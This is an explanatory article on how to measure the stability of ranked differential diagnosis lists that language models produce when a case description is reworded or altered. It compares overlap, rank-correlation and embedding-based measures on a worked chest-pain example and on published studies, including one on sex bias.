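# Measuring how stable a ranked list of possible diagnoses is when a clinical model's input changes

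## Ranked diagnosis lists and what it means for one to be stable

A differential diagnosis list contains the conditions a clinician considers possible for a patient. Doctors draw one up early, from the patient's complaint and the first findings, and use it to decide what to test for and what to treat. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written request, can now produce such lists too, usually ranked from most to least likely. If two people describe the same patient in different words, or one leaves out a detail, the model may return a different list. Researchers measure the difference between lists in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same pair.

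### What the list is for

Mandell (2026) writes in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of a reference manual for clinicians, that every entry on the list should ideally have an estimated probability. New findings change these probabilities. In a patient with chest pain, a swollen and tender leg makes a pulmonary embolism (a clot lodged in an artery of the lung) more likely, and a normal heart tracing and chest X-ray make several other diagnoses less likely. A ranking keeps the order of the diagnoses but drops their probabilities.

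The probabilities matter because treatment is worthwhile only when the disease is likely enough. Let p be the probability of the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it and R the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment breaks even when p × B = (1 − p) × R, which gives a threshold of p = R / (B + R). Mandell gives the example of a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. If the drug kills 1% of the people who do not need it and lowers mortality by 3 percentage points among those who do, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%.

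So a disease can be worth acting on even when it is improbable. If the benefit is nineteen times the harm, the threshold falls to 5%, and a test can be worth doing at a lower probability still if a positive result would raise the probability above the threshold. This arithmetic underlies a rule that emergency doctors learn as students. SAEM's *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a teaching chapter from an American society for emergency medicine, tells them to list all the likely diagnoses and every potentially life-threatening one, however uncommon. Its example is a 71-year-old man with pain in his right flank. He probably has a kidney stone, but he may die if the doctor never considers an abdominal aortic aneurysm.

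Such conditions are called cannot-miss diagnoses, meaning that they are plausible and could kill or disable the patient if nobody considers them promptly. Applying the label takes some judgement. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compares models and physicians by the share of cannot-miss diagnoses in their first lists for 20 teaching cases, but it had to drop two cases because none could be identified. SAEM acknowledges that the rule also has a drawback, since doctors who think only of the worst case order too many tests and may be late to find the ordinary illness.

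A list of possible diagnoses should show which diseases are likely and which would be dangerous to miss, but ranking by likelihood shows only the first. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may have little effect on how the patient fares, while missing a less likely but severe one can have grave consequences. Ranking by likelihood therefore puts some of the most important diagnoses near the bottom, where shortening the list removes them first.

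### How a language model produces one

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gave a medically trained Google model a patient's history, typically about a thousand words long, and asked it for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. Their sample output starts with Sézary syndrome, a rare skin lymphoma, and ends with lupus. The ranks in such a list are the order in which the model wrote the names, since the procedure doesn't calculate ten probabilities and sort them.

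The writing itself proceeds in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. The probability of a token v is

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

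where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose that three diagnoses compete for the fourth line of a list, that each is a single token, and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%. Two runs on the identical case would then disagree about that line roughly half the time at the higher temperature and a little under a quarter of the time at the lower one. The disagreement can spread, because the model conditions each later token on what it has already written. Some of the difference between any two lists may therefore be run-to-run variation that has nothing to do with the wording of the case.

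Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, studied this variation at T = 0.5, with each draw limited to the 30 highest-scoring tokens. Engineers also call that limit "top-k", but for diagnosis lists top-k means the first k diagnoses, such as the top 5. The researchers used embeddings to distinguish changes in the answers' meaning from changes in wording. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a second model computes from a piece of text. That model is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, but a good medical embedding model gives them vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and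 −1 for opposite directions.

### Accuracy and stability

Most research on these lists measures accuracy. The standard measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k entries. In the published version of the Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), the model put the correct diagnosis first in 29% of 302 difficult published cases and somewhere in its top ten in 59%. Physicians working without aids reached 34% for the top ten. The model's two scores show how much the choice of k matters. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* reports that GPT-5.1 tends to include the correct diagnosis among the alternatives but rank something else first. A model that does this scores poorly at k = 1 and well at k = 5.

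Stability compares one list with another, so unlike accuracy, it can be measured without knowing what the patient had.

A model can be perfectly stable and wrong. SAEM describes a 45-year-old man who comes in during winter with headache and nausea that are worse in the morning and improve during the day. The diagnosis not to overlook is carbon monoxide poisoning. A model might list migraine, tension headache, viral illness, sinusitis and dehydration, in that order, however the doctor words the case and however often she submits it. It would score perfectly on every measure of stability, but if the man has carbon monoxide poisoning, its top-5 accuracy on this case is zero. A model's list can also be unstable but accurate, as when the correct diagnosis stays in second place while the other entries change from run to run.

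Shyr and colleagues tested whether repeatability was linked to correctness in ChatGPT-4's answers to 518 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. They ran each question 100 times under each of five prompts. For four of the prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the token probabilities varied less on the correctly answered questions. This is fair evidence that repeatability is a poor guide to correctness, but it is indirect for ranked lists because the study compared whole written answers. The labels of right and wrong also came from an earlier study's answers to the same questions, not from the 100 new runs.

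### Why the list deserves separate study

The largest recent comparison suggests that a model's skill at naming the final diagnosis does not carry over to listing the possible diagnoses. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models three times on each of 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual. Each case moves from the differential diagnosis through testing and the final diagnosis to management, with questions that allow as many options as apply. The models replied in free text. Medical students matched each reply to the options and gave full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

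By that standard the models failed most of the differential questions, often at rates above 80%. They failed least often on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that all the models named it correctly more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information.

The failure rate of 0.80 is compatible with an average accuracy between 0.81 and 0.90 over all the questions, because the failure rate counts a nearly complete answer as a failure. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right in only 20% of attempts. This strict rule is harder on questions with many correct options than on questions with one, but it does not explain the whole gap between differential and final-diagnosis questions. In the study's regression on accuracy, final-diagnosis questions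 scored about 0.21 higher, which is a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rao and colleagues also combined the five kinds of question into one score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's five accuracies on the axes of a radar chart and divide the area of the resulting pentagon by the area for a perfect model. A model with 0.85 on every axis would score 0.85², or about 0.72, and one weak axis pulls down the two triangles that touch it. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64. (The abstract names Gemini 1.5 Flash as the weakest model, while the text of the results names Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

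The result is limited as evidence of what such systems can do at their best. The team turned off the optional reasoning setting in every model that had one, the cases are public and may have been in the training data, and the study had no comparison group of clinicians. The study also does not measure stability. The scores, averaged over 29 cases, varied little across the three runs, but individual lists could still have changed from one run to the next. The scoring also ignored rank.

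### Changing the input

Testing stability requires an input perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the case description given to the model. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) rewords the case, and *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds text that is redundant or irrelevant to the known facts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changes the tone of the text or the patient's gender, and clinicians check whether the correct recommendation should change as a result. One task in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) leaves out the normal findings and asks for a ranked list of ten diagnoses.

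Most of this work scores a single answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* counts a flip when the diagnosis differs before and after the change, or when the model commits to a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. A flip either happens or doesn't, but a ranked list usually changes only in part. It may lose one entry, or two entries may trade places, and whoever measures stability has to decide how much each change matters. The task with ranked lists of ten avoids this decision by recording only whether the final diagnosis is on the list and at what rank, which measures accuracy rather than stability.

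### A chest-pain example

In this invented example, a model receives the notes of a patient with chest pain and returns five diagnoses. Three different changes to the notes produce lists B, C and D. Each differs from the original list in one diagnosis, shown in italics, which has the same rank as the one it replaces.

| Rank | Original list | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute coronary syndrome | Acute coronary syndrome | Acute coronary syndrome | *Stable angina* |
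| 2 | Reflux disease | Reflux disease | Reflux disease | Reflux disease |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism |
| 4 | Costochondritis | *Muscle strain* | Costochondritis | Costochondritis |
| 5 | Aortic dissection | Aortic dissection | *Panic attack* | Aortic dissection |

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Costochondritis is inflammation of the cartilage joining the ribs to the breastbone, and aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. MSD Manuals' *Some Causes of Chest Pain* grades acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection as immediate threats to life. It gives reflux and costochondritis its mildest grade, for conditions that are uncomfortable but usually not dangerous.

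The change in list B hardly matters to the patient, because the old and new entries are both harmless kinds of chest wall pain. The MSD table covers them in a single row.

List C drops aortic dissection, a cannot-miss diagnosis, and replaces it with panic, a benign one. Panic is reasonable to consider, and a guideline's table, *Differential diagnoses of acute chest pain*, includes anxiety disorder. But *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection*, a study of one hospital's records, counted a case as misdiagnosed if the admission notes never mentioned dissection among the possibilities. If a doctor copied list C into the admission notes of a patient with a dissection, the case would count as misdiagnosed.

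List D is harder to judge. Stable angina is also a shortage of blood to the heart, but it comes on with exertion, eases with rest, and is less urgent than a heart attack. The MSD table puts angina in the same row as heart attacks, under the most serious grade, whereas the guideline's table separates stable angina from acute coronary syndrome. List D has therefore changed only a detail if we use the MSD table, but if we use the guideline's table, it has lost the most urgent diagnosis from the top of the list, where a busy reader looks first.

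Most clinicians would probably call B the least important change, but they could disagree about C and D, because C removes a dangerous condition that the model ranked last and D moves down one that it ranked first. Existing measures take three approaches. Some count the diagnoses that two lists share and compare their order, regardless of what kind of condition is missing. Others compare what the diagnoses mean, so replacing costochondritis with muscle strain counts as a small change. A third group weights each diagnosis by the harm of overlooking it, so losing aortic dissection counts far more than losing costochondritis.

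## Comparing lists by shared diagnoses and their order

The simplest way to compare two diagnosis lists is to count the diagnoses they share and check whether their order has changed. Someone must first decide which names refer to the same disease, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one. Once that is settled, anyone scoring the same pair of lists will get the same number. Scoring needs no second language model or panel of doctors, so a hospital can check a published figure by hand.

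Of the other two approaches, comparing meaning depends on which embedding model the researcher picks, and weighting by harm depends on whose judgement of danger the researcher uses. These judgements differ. For example, the two tables classify stable angina differently. Counting shared diagnoses avoids this disagreement because it treats every diagnosis alike.

### Counting shared diagnoses

Suppose that two lists have k entries each and share s of them. Then

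top-k overlap = s / k

Jaccard similarity = s / (2k − s)

The second denominator, used for Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct diagnoses across the two lists. Lists B, C and D each share four diagnoses with the original list, so each comparison has six distinct diagnoses. Their top-5 overlap is 4/5, or 0.80, and their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.667.

For lists of equal length, the two measures rank pairs of lists in the same order, but their scales differ. With k = 5, Jaccard similarity can only be 1, 0.667, 0.429, 0.25, 0.111 or 0. Losing the first shared diagnosis lowers the score by 0.33, while losing the last lowers it by 0.11, so an average Jaccard score over many cases can't be converted directly into an average number of shared diagnoses.

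Both measures ignore order. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) found plain set overlap inadequate for comparing search engine results because it ignores order. Two top-ten lists that are the reverse of each other share all their entries, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. If a model moved aortic dissection to the top of the chest-pain list and acute coronary syndrome to the bottom, the doctor would probably order different tests first, but the overlap would not change.

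Two other simple counts do use the ranks:

exact-rank agreement = (number of ranks at which both lists have the same diagnosis) / k

depth to first divergence = (number of ranks before the first mismatch) / k

Exact-rank agreement is 0.80 for B, C and D, but their depth to first divergence differs. B matches the original for the first three ranks, C for the first four and D for none, so the scores are 0.60, 0.80 and 0. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) uses a distance based on the same idea, 1/r, where r is the first rank at which two rankings differ. This distance is 1/4 for B, 1/5 for C and 1 for D.

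Inserting one diagnosis can reduce both exact-rank agreement and depth to first divergence to 0, even when the lists are otherwise similar. Suppose a model adds a collapsed lung at the top of the chest-pain list, moves the original top four diagnoses down one rank and drops the fifth. The two lists still share four diagnoses in the same relative order, but no rank matches.

### Comparing pairs of diagnoses

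Kendall's tau avoids that problem by looking at pairs. Take every pair of diagnoses that both lists contain. A pair is concordant if the same diagnosis comes first on both lists and discordant if the order flips. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 when the order is the same throughout and −1 when one list reverses the other.

Tau suits complete rankings. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues trained the same neural network ten times on the same hospital records, changing only the random seed. They compared how the ten versions ranked patients by risk of admission, using Jaccard similarity for the highest-risk patients and tau for the whole ranking. For diabetes admissions, the average tau between versions was only 0.59, but it rose to 0.83 when they weighted a patient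 at rank r by 1/(r + 1), so that the top of the ranking counted most. Much of the disagreement was therefore among low-risk patients, whom a hospital would be unlikely to contact anyway.

Each of those rankings contained every patient, but a diagnosis list stops after five or ten entries, and tau can't account for a diagnosis that appears on only one list. The usual remedy is to compute tau on the shared diagnoses alone. Tau is then 1 for B, C and D, even though D has lost its first entry. Tau can even rise as the lists become less similar. If two lists contain the same five diagnoses with one adjacent pair swapped, nine of the ten pairs are concordant and tau is 0.8. Replacing one of the swapped diagnoses on one list with a new diagnosis raises tau to 1.

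Tau can also take only a few values when the lists are short. Four shared diagnoses form six pairs, so each flipped pair lowers tau by about 0.33. With two shared diagnoses, tau can only be 1 or −1, and with fewer than two it is undefined.

### Diagnoses that appear on only one list

Fagin and his co-authors extended Kendall's method to such diagnoses. A list of five does contain some information about an absent diagnosis, namely that it ranks below everything present. They take all the diagnoses on either list, form every pair and add up penalties:

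- If both lists contain both diagnoses, the pair costs 1 when the order differs and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both and the other contains only one, the absent diagnosis counts as lower on the second list. The pair costs 1 if the first list has them the other way round.
- If each list contains a different one of the two, the pair costs 1.
- If one list contains both and the other contains neither, their order on the second list is unknown. The pair costs q, a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher chooses.

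Setting q = 0 assumes that the lists agree wherever the order of absent diagnoses is unknown. Setting q = 1/2 is equivalent to averaging over all possible orders of those diagnoses.

For list B, three pairs of diagnoses each add 1 to the distance, for a total of 3. Costochondritis ranks above aortic dissection on the original list but is missing from B, where dissection remains. Muscle strain ranks above dissection on B but is missing from the original. The third pair is costochondritis, which is only on the original, and muscle strain, which is only on B. The same procedure gives 1 for C and 9 for D. None of these distances depends on q, because each list has lost only one diagnosis. Two lists of five with nothing in common are 25 apart when q = 0, so dividing by that maximum gives 0.12 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.36 for D.

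Spearman's footrule measures how far each diagnosis has moved. It adds up the absolute differences in rank:

footrule distance = Σ |rank on list 1 − rank on list 2|

Fagin and colleagues suggest giving a missing diagnosis rank k + 1. In list B, costochondritis then moves from rank 4 to 6 and muscle strain from 6 to 4, for a distance of 4. List C has a distance of 2 and list D a distance of 10. The maximum distance is 30, so the normalised distances are 0.13 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.33 for D.

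The two distances agree on the order of B, C and D, and they rarely differ much. Fagin and colleagues proved that their versions of Kendall's distance and the footrule stay within constant multiples of each other, however long the lists are. They also wanted a list and its reverse to be about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common. When both distances are scaled from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, a reversed list of five diagnoses has a distance of 0.4 on each.

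Placing a missing diagnosis just below the cut-off is reasonable for measuring how much the model's ranking has moved. A model that puts dissection fifth in one list and sixth in the next has barely changed its ranking. But the rule adds almost nothing to the measured difference when a last-place diagnosis drops out, even though the doctor who reads list C sees only five diagnoses and can't see any ranked lower.

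### Giving the top ranks more weight

Average overlap handles missing diagnoses without assigning them a rank. Let A(d) be the agreement at depth d, which is the number of diagnoses that the first d lines of both lists share, divided by d. Then

average overlap = (1/k) × [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(k)]

For list D, the agreements at the five depths are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and their average is 0.54. List B agrees fully at the first three depths and then has agreements of 3/4 and 4/5, for an average of 0.91. List C's agreement is below 1 only at the last depth, and its average is 0.96. A diagnosis missing from the top line lowers the agreement at all five depths, whereas one missing from the bottom line lowers it only at the last, so differences near the top affect average overlap more even though every depth has equal weight. Fagin and colleagues call 1 minus the average overlap the intersection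 metric.

Average overlap counts how many diagnoses match at each depth, not which ones. The collapsed-lung list has the same agreement as list D at all five depths, so both score 0.54, although the collapsed-lung list keeps acute coronary syndrome in second place and D drops it. The footrule distance is also the same for both lists, at 10, but Kendall's distance is 5 for the collapsed-lung list and 9 for D.

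Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, set out what a measure for incomplete rankings should do. It should cope with entries that only one ranking contains, give high ranks more weight than low ones, and change in only one direction as the comparison goes deeper. They found no existing measure that met all three requirements and proposed rank-biased overlap:

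RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights shrink. One can think of it as the chance that a reader who has reached one line goes on to the next. At p = 0.9, such a reader gets through ten lines on average. Cheng and Deng (2025) note in *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* that only the first entry matters as p approaches 0, and that the weights become equal as p approaches 1.

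The sum runs to infinity, but a diagnosis list does not. If a researcher simply stopped after five lines at p = 0.9, two identical lists would score 0.41. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that people who report RBO typically give an extrapolated score, which estimates the part nobody has seen. For two lists of length k, it assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth continues for ever:

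extrapolated RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + … + p^(k−1)·A(k)] + p^k·A(k)

For list B at p = 0.9, the visible part contributes 0.378 and the extrapolated part contributes 0.590 × 0.8, or 0.472. The total is 0.851 when computed from unrounded values. List C scores 0.869 and list D scores 0.679.

More than half of list B's score thus comes from lines that don't exist. Webber and colleagues also derived lower and upper bounds that allow for any content in the unseen lines. The bounds are about 0.59 and 0.97 for B, and about 0.61 and 0.99 for C. The two scores differ by only 0.018, far less than the width of either range. A smaller p reduces the problem but makes the score depend heavily on the first line. At p = 0.5, the scores are 0.972 for B, 0.988 for C and 0.305 for D. If the researcher asked the model for exactly five diagnoses, average overlap is easier to defend because it uses only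 those five.

Position weights can also go into the Kendall and footrule distances. Chen and Jagadish, whose subject is university and hiring rankings, give the first rank a weight of 1 and each later rank a fixed fraction δ of the weight before it. With δ = 0.5 the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A diagnosis that stays put takes the weight of its rank. For one that moves from rank a to rank b, the weight is

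w = [P(a) − P(b)] / (a − b)

where P(i) is the sum of the first i weights. The two distances are then

weighted Kendall distance = Σ w(x)·w(y), over all pairs x, y whose order differs

weighted footrule distance = Σ w(x)·|W₁(x) − W₂(x)|, over all diagnoses x

where W₁(x) is the combined weight of x and everything above it on the first list, and W₂(x) is the same sum on the second. In an example that Chen and Jagadish give with four items, swapping the first two produces a Kendall distance of 1/4 and a footrule distance of 1/2. Swapping the last two produces 1/64 and 1/32.

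Their formulas require both rankings to contain the same items. The chest-pain lists meet that condition if the researcher adds each list's one missing diagnosis in sixth place. If two or more diagnoses were missing, the researcher would also have to decide how to order them below the cut-off.

| Measure | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Similarities (1 = identical)* | | | |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
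| Jaccard similarity | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Exact-rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Depth to first divergence | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau on shared diagnoses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average overlap | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| *Distances (0 = identical)* | | | |
| Kendall distance, normalised, q = 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Footrule distance, normalised | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
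| Weighted Kendall distance, δ = 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.401 |
| Weighted footrule distance, δ = 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.438 |

Four of the measures give all three lists the same score. The other seven all score C as the smallest change, even though C is the list missing aortic dissection. They score B, which swaps one harmless chest-wall complaint for another, as a larger change.

No weighted average of the agreements at each depth can score list B above list C, even if nearly all the weight goes on the last line. The two lists agree equally with the original at depths 1, 2, 3 and 5, but at depth 4 only C agrees fully. Top-weighting came from search engines, where a result far down the page matters little because few people reach it, but a diagnosis list ranked by likelihood can have a fatal condition on its last line.

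### Male and female versions of the same case

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, applied four of these counts to ranked lists of five diagnoses. Clinicians wrote 50 short cases across 44 specialties, designed so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The team gave the cases to GPT-4o mini (which they call ChatGPT), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, and ran each case ten times per condition at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

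In the first two experiments, the team removed every mention of sex and asked the models to supply it. At temperature 0.5, ChatGPT answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini about 36%. All four models labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. When the team allowed the models to abstain, ChatGPT always did, Claude did in 84% of runs, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

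The third experiment compared diagnosis lists for male and female versions of each case. After merging synonyms, the researchers combined the ten lists for each version into one by taking each diagnosis's median rank and keeping the five that ranked highest. In the table below, "same" means the two merged lists had the same diagnoses in the same order, "reordered" means they had the same diagnoses in a different order, and "changed" means at least one diagnosis differed. These three columns give shares of the 50 cases, and the last four give averages.

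| Model | Temp. | Same | Reordered | Changed | Jaccard | Exact rank | Depth | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.2 | 30% | 16% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| | 0.5 | 18% | 16% | 66% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| | 1.0 | 6% | 14% | 80% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek | 0.2 | 30% | 8% | 62% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| | 0.5 | 28% | 14% | 58% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
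| | 1.0 | 12% | 14% | 74% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 0.2 | 22% | 12% | 66% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| | 0.5 | 18% | 24% | 58% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| | 1.0 | 8% | 20% | 72% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT | 0.2 | 24% | 14% | 62% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| | 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| | 1.0 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

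At temperature 0.5, the diagnoses changed in 58% to 78% of cases. The Jaccard scores suggest less change than these percentages might imply. Cases in the first two columns have a Jaccard similarity of 1, so the remaining cases must average between 0.55 and 0.62 to produce the reported means. Those values correspond to between three and four shared diagnoses out of five. Tau excludes diagnoses that disappeared from the list. It stayed high in most settings, so the diagnoses common to both lists largely kept their order.

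This reading depends on how the team calculated Jaccard similarity, and their explanation contains an error. Their example has four shared diagnoses out of five distinct ones, for a score of 0.80. But two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.667. Their top-5 overlap is 0.80. The error may affect only the example, but if the reported averages are actually overlaps, the changed lists shared only about three diagnoses.

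Merging by median rank adds some uncertainty. The paper doesn't explain what happens to a diagnosis that appears in only some of the ten runs. If the median covers only the runs that include it, a diagnosis named once in second place would rank above one named ten times in third. Medians also produce ties, and the paper doesn't explain how the team broke them. Corsi and Urbano show that settling ties on both lists by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, makes the lists look more alike than they are, while breaking ties at random adds noise.

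It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to the patient's sex. For Jaccard similarity, Tsintsiper and colleagues' analysis of variance found a stronger effect of temperature (F = 17.9) than of model (F = 6.1). They conclude that the choice of model matters most and that temperature has a limited influence, which fits the experiments in which the models guessed the patient's sex but not this result. Temperature controls random sampling, and the study reports no baseline for how much the lists differ between runs on the same input, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. At temperature 0.5, the number of distinct diagnoses across the repeated runs did not differ significantly between the male and female versions for any model.

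The ChatGPT version (July 2024) and the Claude version (February 2025) are also old, and their makers have since replaced both several times. The numbers are therefore better evidence of how the measures behave on real lists than of how current systems respond to a patient's sex.

The researchers illustrate a changed list with a male patient's list that includes pulmonary embolism where the female patient's has panic attack. If the other four diagnoses match, the Jaccard similarity is 0.667, the same as if the model had replaced costochondritis with muscle strain. The paper reports how many diagnoses changed but not which ones, so its results can't show how often women lost a dangerous diagnosis that men kept.

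## Comparing lists by the meaning of the diagnoses

List B replaces costochondritis with muscle strain, and list C replaces aortic dissection with panic attack. Counting shared diagnoses gives both lists the same score. Measures based on meaning are meant to distinguish such changes by giving partial credit when the new diagnosis resembles the old one.

A disease can have several names, so a program that compared diagnoses letter by letter would count a switch from "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" as a change. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 language models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 computer-generated cases. The 80,300 answers contained 4,905 different names, which the researchers reduced to 1,507 disease codes, or about three names per code.

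Meaning also matters when the lists name different diseases. Lim and colleagues give the example of a patient with influenza. A list of other respiratory infections points the doctor to the right part of the body and probably to some of the right tests, while a list headed by migraine does neither. If rewording the case changes the diagnosis from influenza to another viral infection, a measure that treats this as no better than a change to migraine is hard to defend.

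### Deciding whether two names match

The most cautious method still counts the diagnoses that two lists share, but matches them by meaning instead of exact wording. Medical dictionaries group synonyms under one code, so a program can replace each name with its code and compare the codes. This fails when a model writes a name that the dictionary lacks, such as a misspelling or an unusual phrase. Researchers then often ask a second language model whether the two names match.

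Whether a language-model judge counts two diagnoses as a match depends on its instructions. The instructions in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) accept two diagnoses if they are synonyms, if one is a stage or a more specific form of the other, if one is a laboratory sign of the other, or if they differ only in spelling. When Lim and colleagues scored ordinary top-5 accuracy, they asked GPT-4o only whether the predicted diagnosis was correct, yes or no. In one of their cases, the correct diagnosis was spontaneous rib fracture, and a model's list scored zero even though it included rib fracture, which the first set of instructions would have accepted. Lim and colleagues object that such judges are hard to reproduce because the criteria are implicit and vary with the judge and the prompt.

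Generous matching rules cause a different problem, which is that the number of distinct diagnoses in a list can depend on how the program merges matches. Heart attack and unstable angina are both specific forms of acute coronary syndrome, so each matches that name, but they don't match each other. A list that contains all three has one distinct diagnosis if the program merges every matching pair, and two if it merges only names that all match one another.

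Even perfect matching does not change the chest-pain scores. Muscle strain is not a synonym of costochondritis, and stable angina is not a form of acute coronary syndrome, so lists B, C and D all keep a top-5 overlap of 0.80. A measure needs degrees of similarity to give partial credit for related diagnoses.

### One vector for the whole list

The quickest way to score the similarity of two lists is to join the five names in each list into one text, turn each text into a vector with an embedding model, and take the cosine between the two vectors. This doesn't require matching diagnoses between the lists, but it can hide what happened to any one diagnosis.

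Many embedding models compute a vector for every token and then average them. If a token's vector didn't depend on the tokens around it, order wouldn't affect the average, and a list and its reverse would have a cosine similarity of 1. In practice the vectors depend somewhat on the surrounding tokens, so reordering the list shifts the average a little, but a researcher can't tell from the size of the shift which diagnosis moved or how far.

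Averaging also dilutes a replacement. Suppose that each diagnosis has a vector of length 1, that a list's vector is the average of its five, and that any two unrelated diagnoses have a cosine of c. One diagnosis then gives way to another, and the cosine between those two is s. The result is

cosine between the lists = (4 + 20c + s) / (5 + 20c)

If unrelated diseases had a cosine of 0, replacing one of the five diagnoses with an unrelated one would give a score of 0.80, the same as top-5 overlap. Embedding models rarely give cosines that low. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that cosines between names of skin diseases ranged only from about 0.6 to 1.0 in the model it used. With c = 0.6, that replacement gives 0.976, and two lists with no diagnoses in common still score 0.88.

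Longer texts can narrow the range of cosine scores further. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compares the explanations that language models wrote for diagnoses of personality disorder. Even three of the most divergent model variants had an average cosine of 0.92 or 0.93 with the others. A cosine of 0.95 therefore means little without scores from unrelated texts for comparison.

Embeddings can also fail to reflect a single decisive word. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may have highly similar embeddings. A diagnosis list that ends with "aortic dissection, excluded" might likewise have almost the same embedding as one that still includes dissection as a possibility.

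In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used whole-text similarity to test whether a patient's pronouns affect GPT-4.1's reasoning. They took 2,000 medical questions on which physicians had marked the decisive findings, and made extra versions that each left out one finding. Every version came with its original pronouns, with "he" and "she" swapped, and with "they", which made about 23,000 questions of each kind. They then embedded the model's explanations and compared them across pronouns.

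The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86 in the three comparisons, and the fifth percentile was about 0.73 to 0.75. The paper's text gives an average of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but that standard deviation is too small for the spread in the paper's table. To find out what low scores meant, the team read 200 pairs near the fifth percentile in each comparison and labelled the differences. In each set of 200, at least 160 pairs differed in which finding they emphasized, at least 160 differed in the order of priorities, and no more than 12 differed in tone.

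Some pairs therefore differed substantially even though average similarity was high. Ghosh and colleagues describe these differences as shifts in reasoning that occur even when the diagnosis stays the same, but the final answer also changes in three of the four pairs they print. In one, a child with suspected asthma gets a nebuliser in the first answer and a bronchoscopy for an inhaled object in the second. In another, the diagnosis changes from leukaemia to aplastic anaemia. They don't report how often answers changed across the whole set, and readers can't work that out from a similarity score.

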